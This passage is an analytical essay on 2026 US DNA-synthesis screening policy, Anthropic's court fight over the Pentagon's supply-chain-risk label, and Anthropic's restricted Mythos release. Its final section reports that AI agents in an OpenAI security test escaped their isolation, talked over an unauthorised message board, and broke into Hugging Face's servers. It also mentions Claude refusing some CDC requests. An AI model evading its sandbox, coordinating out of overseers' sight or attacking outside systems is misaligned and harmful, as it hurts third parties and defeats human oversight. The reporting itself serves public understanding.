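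In 2002 three scientists in New York State made live poliovirus from a published sequence and synthetic DNA. One of them told The New York Times that the work was meant as a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces two decades of screening policy from that experiment.

### How screening works

The company first confirms the customer's identity and institution, looks for anything odd about the request, and checks that a foreign buyer is not on a sanctions list. Software then compares the order with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins and with public databases of known genes.

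If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert reviews the order. Many of these orders are legitimate, since people who develop vaccines need genes from dangerous viruses. The expert may ask what the DNA is for and whether the customer's institution knows about it, then accept or refuse the order. If the answers don't resolve the concern, an American company can call the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.

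Reporting a customer is awkward for a company because an order can reveal a valuable invention and customers expect discretion. Outside tests have found gaps in screening, and software updates have since narrowed some of them.

### The companies' own protocol

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a tiny, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. That summer seven DNA manufacturers formed a consortium to agree on security practices. The consortium worked out with the FBI how companies should report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually stopped functioning.

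Competition between manufacturers nearly lowered the screening standard in 2009. A group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required human experts to examine orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected but continually updated list of worrying sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many firms already exceeded the proposed standard, and the two companies had dropped the idea by September.

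In November both and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol did require expert review. The five founders had about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, according to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (ATUM). The consortium tightened the protocol in 2017, when members promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories, and revised it again in 2024. Members keep screening records for at least eight years.

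The consortium still represents most of the world's capacity, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but capacity is the wrong measure of safety because a dangerous customer needs only one supplier, however small. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so American rules alone would leave many companies uncovered.

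### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans announced that they had made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA (*Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*). Horsepox is a relative of smallpox and may be extinct in nature. The team hoped it would make a less toxic smallpox vaccine than existing ones. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company where Lederman worked, helped pay for the research, and a commercial manufacturer supplied the DNA, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*.

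Scientists had thought that viruses of this family were too large and awkward to make this way. The experiment suggested that someone could probably recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated decades earlier. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for the promised horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker.

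Screening would probably not have stopped the horsepox order, because the virus was not regulated and the customer was a real university laboratory with a medical purpose. A DNA manufacturer can find out whether a customer is genuine, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the customer's experiment is a good idea. Tonix stood to profit from a vaccine, while everyone shared the risk of showing the world that the method worked, and the public had little say in the decision. Afterwards, the US government and the industry began to consider how to strengthen screening.

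### Why a responsible firm can lose money

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA manufacturer, describes the commercial problem with screening in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a firm that skips it may win the sale.

Some invented numbers show how strong the temptation can be. Suppose two firms share 1,000 orders a year equally. Each order earns $100 before screening, and screening costs $10. If only one firm screens, 200 of its 500 customers get tired of the delays and questions and move to its rival. The yearly profits are:

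- both screen: 500 × $90 = $45,000 each
- neither screens: 500 × $100 = $50,000 each
- only one screens: 300 × $90 = $27,000 for that firm, and 700 × $100 = $70,000 for its rival

Each firm makes more by not screening, whatever the other does. Suppose that without screening there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion, and that screening by both firms would halve that chance. The public would gain an expected $500,000 a year for a screening bill of $10,000, but hardly any of that gain would go to the firms. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because a firm that doesn't screen still benefits from the safety that other firms pay for. This one is worse than most because one firm's refusal to screen can also undo most of the good the other firm does.

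A purchasing rule can change manufacturers' financial incentives without regulating them directly. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 orders come from researchers with government grants, who may buy only from firms that screen. A firm that stops screening while its rival continues loses all its grant-funded customers. It keeps its 200 private orders and gains 80 from its rival, if private customers switch at the same rate as before. Its profit is $28,000, compared with the $45,000 it would make by screening. With these figures, the rule makes screening more profitable once grant-funded buyers make up more than about 36% of the market.

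The real share may well be high enough in the United States, where a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of customers for the longer, double-stranded DNA. But the rule gives no such incentive to a firm that sells only to private customers, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy DNA with federal grant money.

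A law that requires every seller to screen closes that gap, at least within one country. Both firms earn $45,000, and neither has to fear a rival that doesn't screen. The law needs inspections, because a firm that cheated would still earn an extra $25,000.

Shared tools reduce the temptation to skip screening. SecureDNA, a system that began at MIT in 2019, is free to use. It compares orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so customers' designs stay private and nobody can read the database. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, also offers free software. If such tools cut the cost of screening in the example to $2 an order and only ten customers left because of the delay, the reward for cheating would fall from $25,000 to $2,000. Fear of lawsuits or a public scandal might then be enough to keep a firm honest. Some cost would remain, because experts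 still have to review doubtful orders. Companies told the US government in 2020 that expert review was taking up a growing share of their costs as DNA got cheaper.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States published its first voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. The rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The new version was due that August but did not appear until 5 November 2026. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, some researchers were confused about which guidance applied.

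The new policy is stricter than the one it replaced. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for compulsory screening, sets out the main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The 2024 rule let companies vouch for themselves, but suppliers must now use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, must in most cases block any job that an approved system has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

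The policy comes fully into force in October 2027 but covers only people who take federal money for life sciences research. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate's version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor and would make every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States screen its orders and customers. A firm could face a civil penalty of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was already looking ahead to the Congress that begins in January 2027.

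The European Union has proposed a binding rule but not yet passed it. The European Commission's Biotech Act proposal, published in December 2025, would require sellers of listed products to verify who their customers are and whether they have a "legitimate need". Sellers would also have to refuse and report suspicious transactions and keep records for three years, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The duties would also apply to online marketplaces and, with some exceptions, to universities that pass the material on.

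In June 2026 EU health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules, though they agreed their position on a companion directive, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The regulation was still under discussion in October. Austria's federal states had warned that the regulation would move too much power to the Commission, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, wants the law to go further by licensing end users, as governments do for chemicals that can be made into illegal drugs.

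In October 2024, the United Kingdom's science ministry, DSIT, published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. It asks companies to verify every customer and to have repeat customers update their details every 18 months. For some sequences, customers must also prove that they have a legal right to hold them. The guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023. It does little to solve the free-rider problem, because a firm that ignores it can still undercut one that follows it.

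### Flexible standards or binding rules

The industry argues for flexibility partly because of a bad experience with a rigid law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus by genetic similarity to smallpox, a definition that arguably included the harmless relative doctors use as the vaccine. Manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a crime. The first consortium formed in 2006 partly to lobby for better-drafted rules.

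Biology also changes faster than statutes, and scientists still disagree about which sequences are dangerous. American officials have revised their definition more than once. The 2010 guidance covered sequences from regulated organisms, the 2023 version added harmful sequences from any organism, and the 2024 framework at first covered only genes from regulated organisms that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Congress could hardly have passed a new law for each revision, and officials originally chose voluntary guidance partly because it would be easier to update.

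Critics of voluntary standards reply that a flexible rule is no use if the worst firms can ignore it. Gammack, whose company screens, agrees, and predicts that under voluntary guidance "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more". In June 2026 other manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, welcomed the voluntary American guidance in 2010 and urged the government to resist calls for anything stricter. By 2021 she was testifying for a bill in Maryland that would have fined uncertified sellers up to $1,000 a day. (A trade group objected that the matter needed federal regulation, and the bill never reached a floor vote.)

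The two cases are compatible, because a law can require every company to screen while an agency keeps the list of dangerous sequences up to date. The Senate bill proposes roughly this, and its sponsor still promises a "flexible and agile approach", according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Putting the duty to screen into law would also protect it from changes of president. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of such "policy whiplash" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), and the 18 months that the federal government took to replace its cancelled rule support that warning.

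The companies have a commercial interest in supporting regulation, since a binding rule would raise costs for the cheaper rivals that take their customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, among the dangers. But Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign firms would have to comply to sell in the American market.

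Some researchers regard screening as largely for show, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that buy the DNA. Gronvall herself calls it only one measure among many and would like more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). That is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a weaker one against making it compulsory, because screening costs little compared with a vaccine programme and many of the largest manufacturers already do it.

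Checking the companies may prove harder than writing the rules. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a criminal can't tell which companies are lax. If a newspaper named the firms that failed, it would shame them into improving, but it would also show dangerous customers which firms to order from. A public body can avoid this by testing firms and keeping the results private, and the new American policy gives that job to NIST. The bioengineer Drew Endy, of Stanford, said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

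## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had more to fear than a DNA manufacturer that turns away a customer, because its own government could cancel its contracts, ban its products and frighten off its other clients. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's actions, one in favor of Anthropic and one in favor of the government.

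### How the contract broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

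Anthropic's terms were looser for military customers than for the public. Military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), to develop weapons. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

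In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on killing without human supervision and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If he was right about the law, a promise to stay within it would protect Americans from surveillance less than it seemed to.

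The Pentagon grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael later wrote that the questioning raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

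On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the nation's defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

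At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

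### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth signed two letters, each under a different law. Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes section 4713 as rarely used.

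| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
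| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Companies usually challenge a federal agency in a district court first, but the 2018 law requires them to file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, Hickey reported. It also challenged Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott in the district court in San Francisco, because neither was based on the 2018 law. Lawfare pointed out that section 3252 could not have supported a government-wide ban either, because it covers only the Pentagon's purchases. Lin therefore had to judge three government actions and the D.C. Circuit one.

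Lin suspended all three actions on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The law firm Jones Walker stressed that the D.C. Circuit case was not an appeal from Lin's decision.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

The government's whole written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced his decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither, and the government offered none in reply. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each replacement before installing it.

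Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its software. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued with the Pentagon in public.

She held that section 3252 is about covert attacks by adversaries, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters discussed none. The Pentagon's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

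Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, so the company could not correct the mistake about its access to deployed models. It also punished Anthropic for what the company had said. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

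The government's behaviour made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Within a few days, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security and then declared Anthropic a threat to national security. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but objected to the further steps it had taken.

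### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the ruling in the Pentagon's favor. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" in training Claude to refuse certain tasks, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail.

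Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not help it on this point, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

He was also more lenient about procedure. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his mind. The majority held that an earlier warning would have made no difference, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude.

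On free speech, Katsas concluded from the order of events that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the new term, not because it had campaigned for limits on AI. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The department acted only when the company finally refused the term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the passage.

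Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean subversive and deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

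The wording gives the majority's reading some support, because Congress applied "maliciously" to adding unwanted functions but not to "manipulate". But if training a model to behave in a certain way is manipulation, every AI developer manipulates its models, and the definition can't separate a risky supplier from a safe one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether the ruling would also cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills. Henderson's reading avoids such results. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own statements about the law describe quite different threats.

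### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. A company that has not subverted a system as an "adversary" under the narrower law can still fall under the broader one, which covers anyone who manipulates a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

Katsas and Lin disagree about why the government acted. Katsas noted that Anthropic had advocated publicly for years without being punished. Lin noted that the company's two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. So neither the advocacy nor the restrictions alone can explain the timing. The change came in late February, when a single statement by Amodei both gave Anthropic's final refusal and made it public.

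The scope of the punishment is better evidence of motive. A wish to avoid unreliable software can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth told a company that makes army boots not to use Claude for its payroll, or why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it. Lin's case included those wider orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the removal, so each court may be roughly right about the actions it judged.

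The courts also differ on whether the government could act first and hear the company's case afterwards. Katsas accepted that the government needed to move quickly, and the war with Iran began within days. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Hegseth had also allowed six months for the changeover, which suggests that he did not expect imminent sabotage.

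For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but Lin's ruling blocks the boycott and most of the wider federal ban. Contractors can use Claude for other customers, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explained in April. It may be hard to keep that use separate from their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and that office software could be a borderline case.

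On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts seldom grant such rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this request likely to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

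Michael maintained his position on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbid weapons development, but RedState's account of the court record contradicts this. In the same report, CNBC said that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

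### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability for the use of force, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A commander also has to know before an operation what the equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

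The worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nobody was in danger, but a similar refusal during a missile attack could kill people.

But this argument concerns what the Pentagon installs in its own systems. It gives the government a reason to reject Claude, not to keep other companies from buying it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover if the government rejected Claude.

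Anthropic's strongest argument rests on its staff's knowledge of the product. Amodei described the limit on autonomous weapons as a judgement about what Claude could reliably do, much as an engineer might warn that a bridge can't carry tanks. Giving such a warning doesn't amount to claiming authority over the military. If the government punishes these warnings, it will hear fewer of them. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the Pentagon's actions could discourage professional debate about the "catastrophic misuse" of AI.

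The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on engineering grounds. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but his main point was that the law had fallen behind. In a brief supporting him, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described the huge stores of personal data that the Pentagon and other agencies already hold, and argued that AI could search them in ways that invade privacy, discourage speech and single people out unfairly. They may well be right about the law, but that is a political judgement, which a company has no special authority to make for everyone.

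Former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit, and it did not support the Pentagon. Thayer wrote in August that his institute's brief was the only one there on the government's side, though the number of briefs proves little about the law.

A group of Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic. The just-war tradition, which the American bishops applied to nuclear weapons in 1983, is also relevant to autonomous weapons. Under it, someone has to judge whether each attack spares civilians and is proportionate, and answer for the result. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon makes that judgment in advance, without seeing the target. This is a strong reason to keep a person in control, but it does not settle whether a supplier should be the one to insist on it.

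The Pentagon's supporters have also used Anthropic's own warnings to argue against the company. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case. The argument resembles Ben Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons, but such dangers are also a reason to limit officials' power over AI.

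### What a government can do when a supplier refuses

The Pentagon's simplest response to a refusal is to buy from another company. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The company that refused loses only a customer, and several companies remain able to refuse, which keeps power spread out. But switching suppliers can make AI use less safe. If one developer thinks a use is too dangerous and another will allow it, the military ends up with the less cautious supplier, much as a DNA customer can take a refused order to a firm that doesn't screen. A single company's refusal restrains the government only if its rivals also refuse or its product is much better than theirs.

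Negotiated terms can be more precise. Michael objected that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon phoned to ask. That would be unworkable in battle. A contract could instead name a test that a model must pass before it may do a given task unsupervised, so nobody would need to call. Ukraine's trouble with Starlink is another reason to settle such limits in writing beforehand. Good terms divide power between the buyer and the seller, but the public may never see them, and the next secretary can refuse to renew them.

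Excluding a supplier goes further than declining to buy from it, because exclusion also restricts the Pentagon's contractors. It makes sense when a hostile state controls the supplier, but it does more harm than good as a response to open disagreement. The military loses a model that its own secretary admired, and other developers learn to keep quiet about their own models' weaknesses. Exclusion also gives one official great power over companies that depend on federal work. Ordinary procurement law already has ways to deal with an unsuitable subcontractor, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those would not be enough.

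Unlike exclusion, compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have let the Pentagon keep Claude without the restrictions. But a presidential order to deliver the model would not have made it reliable. If Amodei was right about autonomous weapons, this would have put Claude into a job it was badly suited to, over the objections of the company that built it. Compulsion would also have concentrated power more than exclusion does, because a company that can't refuse can't act as a check on the government. It is uncertain whether the act allows the government to rewrite a supplier's terms in this way, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

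A licensing system would set the same conditions for every developer, so none could win a contract by being less careful. It is the best of these options for safety if the regulator has the skill to test the models. Bills now before Congress would give the government some powers of this kind. But an administration could withhold a licence to punish a critic, as Lin found the administration had done with the supply chain label. A licensing law would need to set narrow grounds for refusing a licence and give companies a hearing first. Licences may also favour the largest developers, which can handle the paperwork most easily.

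Public ownership would end companies' veto, because a government that trained its own models could choose their safeguards without bargaining with anyone. It would also be the most complete version of what Max Weber described, with the means of war under a single head. Safety would then depend on whether people inside the government could object and be heard. The state might still rely on private firms for chips, data centres and engineers, as it relies on SpaceX's commercial satellites even for Starshield.

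None of these measures limits what the government may do with AI. The legislation that Schneier and Sanders want would, whoever supplied the software. "All lawful uses" would then be a much safer promise, and Anthropic would have less reason to ask for more.

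## The Mythos release decision and the Hugging Face break-in

AI companies usually learn what a new model can do before outsiders do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could have its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had recognised the danger in advance and made this decision itself. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, but Hugging Face detected the attack first.

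### Holding back Mythos

The public first learned of Mythos through a leak. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic misconfigured its publishing software and exposed a blog post in which it predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected that less careful developers might soon have similar models.

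The company therefore gave Mythos to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It chose the partners itself, seeking organisations responsible for "the infrastructure billions of people depend on", according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which does not show how many had been repaired.

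Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Since defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them, the review supports Anthropic's fears better than the company's claims about defence.

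General users waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Vetted organisations could use a separate version, Claude Mythos 5. This arrangement let most people use the new model for ordinary work, but its safety depended on the safeguards recognising dangerous requests.

Restricting a model also works only if the company can keep intruders out. In October the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic said the agents had not reached any model weights, the files needed to run a model.

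### Whether Anthropic should have decided alone

In April, no regulator or court had to approve Anthropic's plan. The company judged how dangerous its own product was and decided who would get protection first. Many of the launch partners were among the richest technology companies in America, and some, including Google and Amazon, had also invested in Anthropic. A small hospital or water company depended on its suppliers being on the list for early protection.

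After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made the general objection that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI. His own company, for example, had to investigate the attack with open-source models. OpenAI did not admit it to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models until afterwards.

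But releasing Mythos to everyone would also have been one company's decision, and much harder to reverse. There was good reason to give the partners access first, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects a great many people who never deal with Anthropic. The selection seems sensible to me as an emergency measure, but its weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic could make it reconsider if it had chosen badly.

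The government did gain a say later. Anthropic's record of releases, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, shows that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. By then, the company was working with the government while the defence department was trying to exclude it as a supplier. Government approval adds a check for Americans, but organisations in other countries still depend on a decision they can't influence.

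### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test ran copies of the models, called agents, that each worked through a task alone. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet, but they found ways to reach both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

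The dates below come from two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August 2026: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report.

| 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
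| 5 July | After a system failure, OpenAI takes the affected software offline, and testing resumes two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The important failure came before the attack. In early July, OpenAI's security incident leaders did not understand that agents were communicating, although other staff had seen the message board weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

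Accounts differ over which company alerted the other first. Martin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI learned of the hack only when Hugging Face informed it weeks later. The delay can't have been weeks, because OpenAI admitted its part eight days after the attack ended. California also says in its lawsuit that Hugging Face informed OpenAI, but only days later. OpenAI says its own alert came first and that it made the connection while contacting Hugging Face about exposed passwords and keys. In every account, Hugging Face had detected the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents.

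### What METR was able to investigate

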